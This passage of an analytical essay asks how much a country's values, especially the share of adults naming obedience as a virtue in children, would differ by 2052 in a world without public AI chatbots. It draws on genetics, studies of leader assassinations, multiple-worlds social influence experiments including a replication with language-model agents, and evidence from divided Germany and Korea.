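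One person's delay soon affects others. In an interview published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the Oxford philosopher explains that helping somebody across a road slightly shifts the timing of everything that person does for the rest of the day, including their dealings with other people. Eventually the shifts reach a couple who were going to conceive a child that day. In the no-AI question, this process can begin before the weather changes, because people who would have spent an evening with a chatbot do something else.

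Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations per parent. A couple can therefore produce about 70 trillion combinations, not counting the reshuffling inside chromosomes (Shiller 2020, *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*). If the couple conceives in a different month, both the egg and the sperm are different, and the chance of getting the same combination is about one in 70 trillion. If only the sperm is different, the chance is about one in 8.4 million.

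The least certain step is the claim that a tiny delay changes which sperm reaches the egg. Greaves refers to a delay of fractions of a second, and Gregory Lewis to one of a minute. The claim is a reasonable inference because so many sperm compete, but nobody can rerun a conception to check it. The argument would still hold if the claim were somewhat exaggerated, because once the weather differs everywhere, many couples will conceive hours or days earlier or later than they otherwise would, and some in a different month.

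The best-known version of the argument relies on descent instead. Shiller retells the philosopher James Lenman's story of a bandit who, a century before the birth of Jesus, spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany, an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. On average, each altered person leads to at least two in the next generation. Doubling alone would take 33 generations, or about eight centuries, to turn one altered person into eight billion. But Lewis adds "horizontal contagion", in which people who behave slightly differently change when those around them conceive. Together with the weather, this could affect almost every conception on Earth within a year.

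Whether a child with the same parents but different genes is a different person is partly a question of definition. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that our criteria for being the same person across possible worlds are too vague for fine judgements. A survey of values doesn't require an answer, because it matters only that the two children could easily respond differently. Lewis suggests using siblings to gauge how different they would be, and notes that they would differ in sex about half the time. A reader of the essay replies that siblings exaggerate the difference, because they also have different places in the family and grow up in different years. The sex of a child can also affect how many more are born. Parents who want a son may stop after having one, so a third child in one history may have no counterpart in another.

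### The share of new adults

The people in question are those conceived after the disturbance has spread. To allow for the spread and for pregnancy, we can assume that they are born from about a year after the branch point. The US Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) put the number of American adults in July 2024 at about 267 million. If the age structure stayed the same, these would be the shares of adults who don't exist in our history:

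| Years since the branch point | Ages of the new adults | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.7 per cent |
| 30 | 18 to 28 | 18.4 per cent |
| 50 | 18 to 48 | 52.3 per cent |
| 80 | 18 to 78 | 94.2 per cent |

These shares are probably slightly too high, because the country is ageing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Slower Population Growth, Economic Growth, and U.S. Fiscal Prospects*, expects the share of the population over 65 to rise from 17 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2100. The population of a younger country would change faster.

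New people make up less than a fifth of American adults in 2052, the date of the no-AI question, and become a majority only after 49 years. The rest of the adults in 2052 were alive or in the womb in November 2022. Their opinions may also differ after thirty years of different jobs, friends and marriages, but they have the same genes, and the older ones had the same childhood.

### Why the average may hardly change

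Replacing a fifth of the adults sounds as if it should change the result of a survey. By itself it would barely do so. Suppose that each new adult, in either history, has a 30 per cent chance of naming obedience, independently of the others. For *N* people who each have a chance *p*, the typical random variation (the standard deviation) is

√(*N* *p*(1 − *p*)) in the number of people, and √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) in the share.

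With 49 million new adults, that is about 3,200 people, or 0.007 percentage points. Among all adults, it is about 0.001 points. An ordinary poll could not detect a difference this small.

This calculation also bears on a disagreement among moral philosophers. G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act become trifling with time. In lecture slides on the problem, Greaves rejects this because even trivial acts change who is born. She also argues that the unforeseen effects don't cancel out, because they add up like a random walk. Someone who takes a hundred steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends up about ten steps from the start. Greaves is right about totals, which matter to a philosopher adding up an act's good and bad consequences. The 3,200 would be larger in a larger population. But a survey measures a share, and the random variation in a share shrinks as the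 population grows.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the chance is 30 per cent in both histories. This is plausible at first because the new people grow up with the same generation of parents. Somebody born in late 2023 could hardly have an adult child before about 2060, so until then almost every adult has parents who were conceived before the disturbance. The schools, churches and laws also start out the same. The assumption becomes harder to defend later, when the new people raise their own children in institutions that other new people run.

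Shiller thinks that even then most everyday acts would leave the odds almost unchanged. The people who exist because of an act are as genetically diverse as those who would otherwise have existed, and countless later accidents alter history in all directions. He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails just as often. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin is used for the next toss. By the hundredth toss, the chance of getting the side that the starting coin favours is just under 51 per cent.

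How long this takes depends on how often reversals happen. By the same rule, the chance after thirty tosses is still about 65 per cent. If each toss stood for a year, the choice of the first coin would matter a good deal at the date of the no-AI question. Shiller also limits the argument to routine acts that start no lasting trend, so it doesn't rule out a systematic effect of keeping language models from the public for thirty years.

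The survey calculation also assumed that people form their opinions independently, but they influence one another. At the other extreme, if every new adult copied one of a hundred preachers, teachers and entertainers with equally large followings, each of whom independently had a 30 per cent chance of favouring obedience, the share of new adults who favour obedience would typically vary by 4.6 percentage points instead of 0.007. Replacing individuals therefore matters most where a few of them have great influence.

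### Leaders who live or die by chance

Most of the people who will lead countries in 2052 are already adults, so the accidents that matter over thirty years mainly affect which of them gain and keep power. Such accidents can happen very soon. George W. Bush became president after winning Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and a difference in the weather could easily change an equally close result. In July 2024, less than twenty months after the branch point, a bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear at a rally in Pennsylvania. If the weather had been different since 2023, he would almost certainly not have stood in exactly the same place with his head at the same angle.

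Examples like these don't show whether a country would have developed differently under another leader. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) tested this statistically. They searched newspaper archives for assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. In 251 of the attempts, the attacker used a weapon, such as by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. Within this group, Jones and Olken compared what followed when the leader died with what followed when the leader survived.

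Jones and Olken reasoned that attackers choose their moment, but that luck largely decides whether the leader survives. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders instead. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had kept him from flying and he had to catch a train. As a check, Jones and Olken compared conditions in the year before successful and failed attempts, including democracy, war and the leader's age and time in office. Of eight variables, only population size differed clearly, and the eight together did not predict success.

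A transition to democracy by the year after an assassination attempt was 13 percentage points more likely if the autocrat died than if he survived. Ten years after the attempt, the country was 19 points more likely to be a democracy. After twenty years this difference was much smaller, but changes of leader between 11 and 20 years after the attempt were 21 points more likely to follow the country's rules, as opposed to happening through a coup, for example. The death of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions.

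The comparison is persuasive because a few centimetres often separated death from survival. In their strictest test, Jones and Olken compared the deaths only with the 40 cases in which the leader was wounded but survived. The estimates stayed about the same size, although some were no longer statistically significant. The exact figures are uncertain, especially for the later years, because the study includes only 59 deaths.

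Jones and Olken also tried to separate the effect of success from that of failure by comparing each with similar years without an attempt. This comparison is less reliable because attempts don't happen at random. The death of an autocrat again made a transition to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely, while a failed attempt made it about one point less likely. Because about three-quarters of attempts fail, an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of a transition by only about three points on average. That chance therefore depends much more on whether an attempt succeeds, which depends on luck, than on whether one is made.

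This seems to conflict with Shiller's view that later accidents cancel out the effects of an act. He compares the generations between Lenman's bandit and Hitler to shuffling a pack of cards. Putting a certain card on top before the shuffle doesn't make it more likely to be on top afterwards, and sparing an unknown woman two thousand years earlier didn't make a dictator more likely either. But once an autocrat is in office, the accidents that led to their rule have already happened, and whether that person lives can affect a country for at least a decade.

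Even so, assassinations explain only a little of the difference between candidate worlds. Jones and Olken put a given leader's yearly chance of being assassinated at under 0.3 per cent in recent times, so a country's chance of losing a leader to assassination over thirty years is below 9 per cent. Multiplying this by the 13-point effect gives a change of about one point in an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy. Chance can change the leader on many more occasions through elections, illnesses and coups, but these are harder to study because the state of the country also influences them.

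Natural deaths provide a second test. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains that ordinary changes of leader are a poor way to measure a leader's effect on the economy, because the economy also affects who holds power. Coups are less likely when growth is good, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They found that growth changed with the leader, most strongly in autocracies with few constraints on the leader's power. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

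*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) later estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. This is compatible with the earlier result, because evidence can show that leaders vary in their effects without showing which ones were good for growth. For the no-AI question, it means that accidents of leadership probably make some candidate worlds richer than others, but we usually can't say whether a particular substitute would have made a country richer or poorer.

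None of these studies measured values. A new leader could change attitudes to obedience through schools, laws or prosperity, but each takes time and may have only a weak effect. The results for democracies suggest that in many of the countries where pollsters ask about obedience, institutions limit how much one leader's death can change.

### Substitutes and simultaneous discoveries

Some events may happen whoever is in charge. Jones and Olken found no sign that new wars were more or less likely to begin after a successful assassination than after a failed attempt. They remark that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have broken out even if Franz Ferdinand had survived. The archduke isn't in their data, though, because he was only the heir to the throne. An average over many attempts can't settle his case, but it supports the more general idea that conditions sometimes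 matter more than the person who dies.

There is better evidence for discoveries that somebody else would have stepped in. In 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay in which Alfred Russel Wallace had independently worked out evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Such cases, where the substitute actually existed, support Lewis's view that relativity didn't depend on Einstein. However, famous coincidences are a selected sample. Once a discovery is widely known, nobody can make it again independently, so we can't easily tell how long others would have taken without the first discoverer.

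Lewis suspects that the character of the great religions, by contrast, did depend on their founders. Ideas about raising children may be closer to science in this respect. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock's hugely popular manual of 1946 encouraged parents to be affectionate and flexible, whereas the psychologist John B. Watson's manual of 1928 had warned them against hugging and kissing their children. If Spock had never been born, nobody would have written the same book. But Anderson and Mary Aldrich had already recommended responding to babies' own needs in *Babies Are Human Beings* (1938), so gentler advice would probably have reached parents anyway, perhaps more slowly.

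Lewis thinks it is nearly impossible to imagine the twentieth century with everyone replaced by a sibling, although some broad predictions about technology and population growth might still hold. His one-sentence summary of the human past is even less detailed, covering only hunting and gathering, agriculture and the industrial revolution, all of which seem robust to such a change. An individual's influence on attitudes to obedience also depends on how detailed the question is. Without one popular author, the share of adults naming obedience in a given year might differ by a percentage point or two, even if the long decline in strictness would have happened anyway.

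## Do opinions come out the same when a group starts over?

Replacing a fifth of a country's adults hardly changes a survey's results if people form opinions independently, but it can change the results noticeably if they copy one another. Sociologists study copying with "multiple worlds" experiments. They randomly assign comparable people to several isolated groups, or worlds, that start out alike. Within each world, people respond one after another, and each sees some information about earlier members' choices. The researchers then compare how the worlds turned out.

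These experiments are the closest anyone has come to rerunning a society. Each world contains different people, so the worlds resemble Gould's replay from a slightly altered start. To see how much the difference in people matters by itself, researchers also run a control group whose members don't see each other's choices. If random halves of the control group agree but the worlds where people see each other's choices don't, the disagreement comes from people influencing one another.

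### Forty-eight unknown songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported the best-known experiment of this kind, usually called the Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants in their own group, or "world", had downloaded each song.

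The two experiments each had eight worlds that showed download counts and one that didn't. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, the worlds with counts listed the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

Every song started with zero downloads. In both experiments, popular songs got a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds with counts than in the world without them, so showing the counts had a systematic effect. But the songs that benefited differed from world to world, and differed more in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues point out that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of listeners.

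A song's quality, measured by its popularity in the world without counts, limited how far it could move in the rankings. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the very top was fairly stable. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that one song was the most popular in seven of the second experiment's eight worlds. In the eighth, it lost to a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere.

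### Parties that swap sides

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design to study political opinions. They recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans in the United States for two experiments, each with ten worlds. In eight of the ten, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, though not by how much. In the other two, they did not have this information. The twenty statements, one of which was about obedience, concerned unfamiliar issues such as robot lawyers, a licence for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

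In the first experiment, a survey of 2,271 people, knowing which party was more favourable pushed the parties apart. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 29 percentage points, versus about 10 in worlds without this information. This widening was systematic, but which party took which side was largely accidental. On 13 of the 20 issues, the parties swapped sides between worlds. For example, in one world a majority of Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character while Republicans opposed it, and in four other worlds the sides were reversed.

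Macy and colleagues also compared every pair of the eight worlds on every statement. The party more likely to agree differed in 49 per cent of these 560 comparisons, about as often as two coin tosses differ. This figure is hard to reconcile with the lead changing on only 13 issues. The most even split of eight worlds is four against four, which makes 16 of the 28 pairs differ, or 57 per cent. Even if all 13 issues had split this way, the average over all twenty would have been only 37 per cent. Macy and colleagues must therefore have counted the 13 by a stricter standard, perhaps ignoring very small leads.

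Sampling error doesn't explain the differences between the worlds. With about 114 members of each party in a world, chance alone would make the gap between the parties differ by seven or eight points from one world to another, but the average difference was 28 points.

The first few people to respond strongly influenced the result. The party gap among the first ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, accounting for about 45 per cent of the variation. The gap in the worlds without influence had a correlation of only 0.18 with the later respondents' gap, accounting for about 3 per cent. The article elsewhere gives this second correlation as 0.43, but even then the gap among the first ten was the better predictor.

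Social influence also linked opinions that had little to do with each other. Of the 190 pairs of statements, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds. But on average, the correlations in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in another's. The correlations in any single world were therefore mostly accidental, and a poor guide to which opinions naturally belong together.

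The second experiment turned the survey into a game. Its 2,310 participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with a statement, and they first had to choose an explanation for the party's position. This weakened social influence, although Macy and colleagues had expected it to have the opposite effect. Participants went against the earlier responses in 38 per cent of their predictions, possibly because the explanations had drawn their attention to the content of the statement. The worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The same statements were therefore much less contingent in this experiment than in the first.

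### The side a party takes and the total support

The no-AI question is about a whole country, but what changed between these worlds was which party was keener on a statement. The parties can swap sides without changing the overall level of agreement. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement in one world, and the figures are reversed in another. If there are equal numbers from each party, half of the participants agree in both worlds.

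Macy and colleagues report the gap between the parties but not how much total support varied. Their closest measure is how often the majority within a party switched sides, which happened in one party in 40 per cent of the comparisons and in both in 20 per cent. If only one party's majority switches, total support probably changes too, but if both switch in opposite directions, it may hardly change. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that early accidents can decide which party adopts a new opinion, but much weaker evidence about the share of a population that holds it.

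Party positions could still affect the share later. If the party that happened to adopt strict child-rearing won elections, it could change what schools expect of children. None of the experiments lasted long enough to include such an effect.

### False starts that correct themselves

An early lead lasts only if people keep choosing the leading option at least as often as their predecessors did. Van de Rijt gives an example in which 15 per cent of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preference and what it sees, 55 per cent choose A. The third group then sees an average of 75 per cent, so 45 per cent choose A. The lead keeps shrinking even though earlier choices strongly influence each later group.

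Real choices often follow this pattern. Van de Rijt divided the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared both with the ranking in the world without counts. The average correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second, and it increased in 15 of the 16 worlds. The worlds' song rankings were therefore becoming more alike, at least while the experiments lasted.

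For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a later version of the Music Lab with 12,207 participants and showed some of them false download counts. In two worlds, they showed the true counts for a while and then inverted the chart, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and the reverse. Over time, most songs' false popularity became real. But van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that, in every pair of songs the inversion had put in the wrong order, the better song was gaining on the worse one. Among the later participants, the best song already had more downloads than the worst in both worlds, though only 75 to 74 in one of them. The two accounts are compatible, because a false lead can last for a whole experiment and still be shrinking.

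Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment to see where the process ends, with 5,068 participants and seven questions, each a choice between two options, such as two works of art or two pieces of music. The less appealing option started with more than a hundred fictitious votes and its rival with fewer than ten, a lead of about 93 per cent to 7. After roughly 3,500 people had chosen, the less appealing option had lost its lead on all seven questions. Over the whole run, between 34 and 43 per cent of participants chose it, within five points of the control group's share on every question.

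The result changed when van de Rijt showed participants only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The less appealing option now kept its lead on two of the seven questions. A less appealing way of bringing up children may therefore keep an early lead for longer where few people meet anyone who does it differently.

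### Why some leads last

The political experiment showed no such correction. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging. They had designed the experiment to prevent such correction. In the Music Lab, each person who downloaded an unpopular song raised its count, which made it look less unpopular to the next person. In the political experiment, a Democrat who disagreed with other Democrats changed nothing that later participants could see, unless enough people did so to reverse the lead. Macy and colleagues defend this design as realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy but not by how much.

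*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when a lead will last. An option's chance of being chosen can jump when it moves from just behind its rival to just ahead. If that jump is greater than the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular, the less appealing option can keep a majority indefinitely.

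Suppose that when A and B are equally popular, people choose A 45 per cent of the time and B 55 per cent, so *d* is 0.1. If *M* is 0.2 and only which option is ahead matters, people choose A 35 per cent of the time when it is behind and 55 per cent when it is ahead. A world in which A gets ahead early can settle at 55 per cent for A, while others settle at 35. If *M* were only 0.05, people would choose A less than half the time even when it was ahead, so A would lose any lead and every world would end up near the same share.

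Gelastopoulos and colleagues also prove that when *M* is greater than *d*, the probability that the less appealing option ends up with a lasting majority is at least

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*].

In the example this is about 13 per cent, so most worlds might still settle on B.

They tested the rule on van de Rijt's seven choices, the twenty political statements, and thirty trivia questions from another experiment. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 items where *M* was greater than *d*, but for only 5 of the 26 where it wasn't. The main test used the same data to estimate *M* and to check the outcome, so the fit looks somewhat better than it would on new data. A check on separate data gave largely consistent results.

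For the political statements, the rule compares the two parties. On 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to agree without influence was more inclined to agree in at least one world with influence. That count fits the 49 per cent much better than the original 13 does. The 2024 version of *The marginal majority effect* adds that the jump was largest for geometry questions, where many people were unsure of the answer, and seemed smaller for matters of taste.

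### Random behaviour can make groups more predictable

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a group's behavior can become easier to predict when individuals behave more erratically. They used simulations based on a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins an activity once a certain percentage of the group has joined.

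Suppose each person in a group of a hundred has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person acts unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person acts and nobody follows. Two almost identical groups end up with very different outcomes, which seems to illustrate contingency well.

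But the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of taking part instead:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*T* − *L*))).

Here *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the group already taking part, and a larger *m* means less randomness. With *m* at 0.2, people departed from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. The simulated groups had a hundred members and an average threshold of 25. When members followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the small amount of randomness, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, because someone always acted early and raised participation to the next person's threshold.

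Group size mattered a lot. Groups of a thousand took only ten steps, but groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. Randomness also made some groups less predictable. Groups with too few willing starters would certainly have failed without it, but with it a few took off by accident.

For the no-AI question, this means that constant small accidents, such as those the weather causes, needn't widen the cross-world spread. In a large country, they may instead get every candidate world past the same temporary obstacle. This is only a possibility, since the simulations model people joining one activity and nobody has measured such thresholds for views on raising children.

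### The Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models in place of people. They ran 168,480 agents, each a copy of a model instructed to play a person with particular musical tastes. Each agent selected four of 48 new songs by title, received the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran each model in one world that didn't show recommendation counts and sixteen that did.

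Most models followed the crowd more than people had. When the counts appeared beside songs in random order, the agents' recommendations differed from their independent choices about nine times as much as in the human experiment, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When the most recommended songs came first, the difference was about four times as large as in the human experiment, and the models' worlds showed no consistent movement back towards the independent ranking. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were in order of popularity.

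Hashemi and colleagues caution that people in the original experiment listened to the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between people and models. Each world also consisted of copies of a single model, unlike any human population. Still, if people came to rely on such systems for their opinions, there might be more incidental divergence among worlds with language models than among worlds without them.

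### From new issues to old values

Macy and colleagues chose statements that few people had thought about, but none of those they pretested was entirely free of existing opinion. Nearly every adult, for example, has some experience of obedience, as a child if not as a parent. They don't doubt that strong religious and cultural commitments shape opinions on established controversies, but their results concern new ones.

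The rule about *M* and *d* makes this limit more exact. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults in a country like the invented A would name obedience if they had no idea what others thought. Then *d* is 0.4, and *M* would have to be greater than 0.4 to guarantee that a lasting majority for obedience was possible. The largest jump was about 0.17 in van de Rijt's experiment and about 0.35 in the political one, where participants saw only the lead. In a country like B, where opinion is evenly divided, *d* is close to zero, and even a small jump could let accidents decide which side has the majority. Nobody can measure *d* for a real country, because its citizens have been influencing each other all their lives.

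The experiments were also small and short. A world in the political experiment had about 230 members, who each responded to a statement once and never spoke to one another. They had no time to change their minds, and no new generation grew up among them. Some of these limits probably made the worlds more alike than real societies would be. Macy and colleagues expect that conversation, pressure to conform and political campaigns would have strengthened social influence.

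Over thirty years, people will also face new issues as unfamiliar to them as robot lawyers were to those participants. If a country starts to argue about whether schools should punish children for disobeying a teacher online, the first few people to speak up may determine which party takes the stricter side. Parents who had never connected obedience with politics might then adopt their party's position.

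## How much have values depended on the accidents of history?

The governments that occupied Germany and Korea after the Second World War divided each country, which no experimenter could do. The halves then lived under very different institutions for at least forty years, longer than the thirty years in the no-AI question.

### Two Germanies

East Germany was a communist state from 1949 until it joined West Germany in 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) studied how communist rule had affected people's views of government. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that returns to the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002 its interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The five possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces", and Alesina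 and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the two most pro-state answers as support for the state.

In 1997, people who had lived in the East were more likely to favour the state than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation, by 14.5 to 17 percentage points depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the gap kept shrinking at a steady pace, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification, between about 2010 and 2030.

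The gap was much wider among older people. It was between 21 and 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, and between 3 and 11 points among those born after 1975, who had spent only their childhood and early adolescence under communism.

About a third of the difference arose because communism had left the East poorer, so its inhabitants gained more from redistribution, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier draft. The rest seems to reflect different views of what government is for. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out.

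The forecast of steady convergence soon failed. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added the 2017 responses and found that since 2002 the gap had narrowed significantly on only one of the five questions, support for the unemployed. On support for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points. It had shrunk by just 1.5 points in fifteen years, and at that pace it would take another 98 years to close.

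Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found some of the difference even among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived under communism. Those with at least one East German parent were more inclined to favour the state, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the questions. Being born in the East had no detectable effect of its own, which suggests that parents mattered more than neighbours or schools.

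Whether forty years of separation made a large difference to the values of East and West Germans depends on how finely those values are compared. In 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans held the state responsible for the unemployed, and 48 and 35 per cent respectively held it responsible for families. The shares differ, but the majority answer to each question was the same in both regions.

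### A border older than communism

These comparisons treat West Germans as a control group, which works only if the two populations started out alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought they did, because incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war. But Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found large differences in data from more than 850 pre-war counties. The Allies had drawn the border along the boundaries of old German states and Prussian provinces, so it separated regions with distinct histories.

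| | Before the division | After reunification |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Left-wing parties won 41 per cent of the vote in the future East and 25 per cent in the future West (1924) | East Germans favour a larger role for the state, and the gap has partly closed |
| Women's work | 38.5 per cent of women in the East had jobs outside domestic service, and 32.5 per cent in the West (1925) | East Germans favour more equal roles for men and women, with no sign of convergence |
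| Births outside marriage | 10 per cent in the East, 6.7 per cent in the West (1937) | 58.1 per cent in the East, 26.5 per cent in the West (2009) |

Migration then made the two sides less alike. About a fifth of the East's population moved to the West before the Berlin Wall closed the last gap in the border in 1961. Those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state. Their move would have increased support for a large state role in the East and reduced it in the West even if nobody had changed their mind.

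Becker and colleagues still conclude that communism had an effect, though probably a smaller one than many studies report. The best evidence for it is the convergence after 1990, because there is no obvious reason why a regional difference that predated communism would start shrinking as soon as the two regions shared the same institutions. The wider gap among older people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the oldest East Germans had grown up in regions that already leaned left and belonged to the generations that had chosen for themselves whether to leave.

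Reunification hardly changed some attitudes. Becker and colleagues cite studies finding that East Germans trust other people less than West Germans do, with no sign of convergence. Part of this gap may also predate Germany's division, since Protestants in the East took communion much less often than those in the West even before the First World War. But according to research cited in *How to explain the German East–West divide*, East and West Germans no longer differ on whether democracy is legitimate, although East Germans are less satisfied with how it works.

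The closest German evidence on obedience comes from *After the Wall* (2010), which interviewed 282 mothers and 207 fathers in the years after reunification. East German parents were more protective and less permissive than West German parents, and East German fathers were more traditional and authoritarian. The researchers attributed part of this to closer ties with relatives and fewer friendships outside the family. Without comparable interviews from before the division, we can't tell how much of the difference communism produced. But East Germans also had more equal views about men and women, which suggests that institutions that push one value in a liberal direction may leave a related one unchanged, or push it the other way.

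### Korea

Korea's division has lasted much longer, but the evidence is weaker because nobody can freely survey people in the North. In *Do Institutions Affect Social Preferences?*, North Korean refugees and South Korean students played games in which one player decided how to split money with an anonymous partner. The refugees behaved less selfishly and expressed less support for the market economy and democracy.

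This fits the German pattern, and the researchers report that it holds after adjusting for income differences and sample selection. But refugees are a small and unusual group who decided to flee, and such adjustments can account only for measured characteristics. A second study, *A tale of two Koreas*, did not rely on students and compared refugees with other South Koreans. It found more self-interested behaviour among refugees who had traded in markets in the North. Trading may have made them more self-interested, or more self-interested people may have been more likely to trade.

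### Pushing and drifting

The divided countries show how far a state can push people's values. For forty years the East German state controlled the schools, the press and most of the jobs, and it always pushed in the same direction, so any part of the gap it produced is a systematic effect. To measure incidental divergence, we would need two Germanies with the same institutions that differed in 1949 only in the position of one air molecule. The gap of about 15 points is therefore not an estimate of how far a country's values drift by accident.

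The East German case is more useful for estimating the systematic effect of language models, which would also act for decades. Even with all the state's power, the gap on questions that communist teaching directly addressed was roughly 15 points, and some of that gap probably existed beforehand. Chatbots have no comparable power over people's lives, and different chatbots needn't influence people in the same direction, so a 15-point effect on attitudes to obedience would be surprising. It is still possible, because people may resist chatbots less than they resisted official propaganda.

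### Does prosperity settle what people value?

Modernisation theory gives a reason to think that accidents matter little to values in the long run. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that values follow economic development. People who are poor and insecure put the group first and want obedient children. As they become richer and safer, they care more about self-expression and personal freedom, which Welzel calls "emancipative values". If this is right, candidate worlds in which a country grows equally rich would end up with similar shares of adults naming obedience as a quality they want in children, whoever had governed the country.

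Researchers have tested this theory mainly with the World Values Survey. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed responses that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely the national averages were spread on each of 40 questions, and found that the spread had grown over time for 27 of them. The question about obedience was among the seven that diverged most, and its spread increased by 42 per cent. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

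Wealth was still the best predictor of which countries had similar values, but getting richer did not have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, output per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Countries near each other became more alike, and countries with similar religions had similar values even after Jackson and Medvedev allowed for wealth.

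These results count against the simplest form of modernisation theory, but they don't refute the idea of a common direction. If the share naming obedience falls from 40 to 20 per cent in one country and from 45 to 40 per cent in another, the share has declined in both, but the gap between them has grown from five points to twenty. Most of the increase in spread also took place in the earlier rounds of the survey, and the spread has since levelled off. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports that the unwritten rules for everyday behaviour have loosened overall. At least one country, Pakistan, has moved the other way on obedience.

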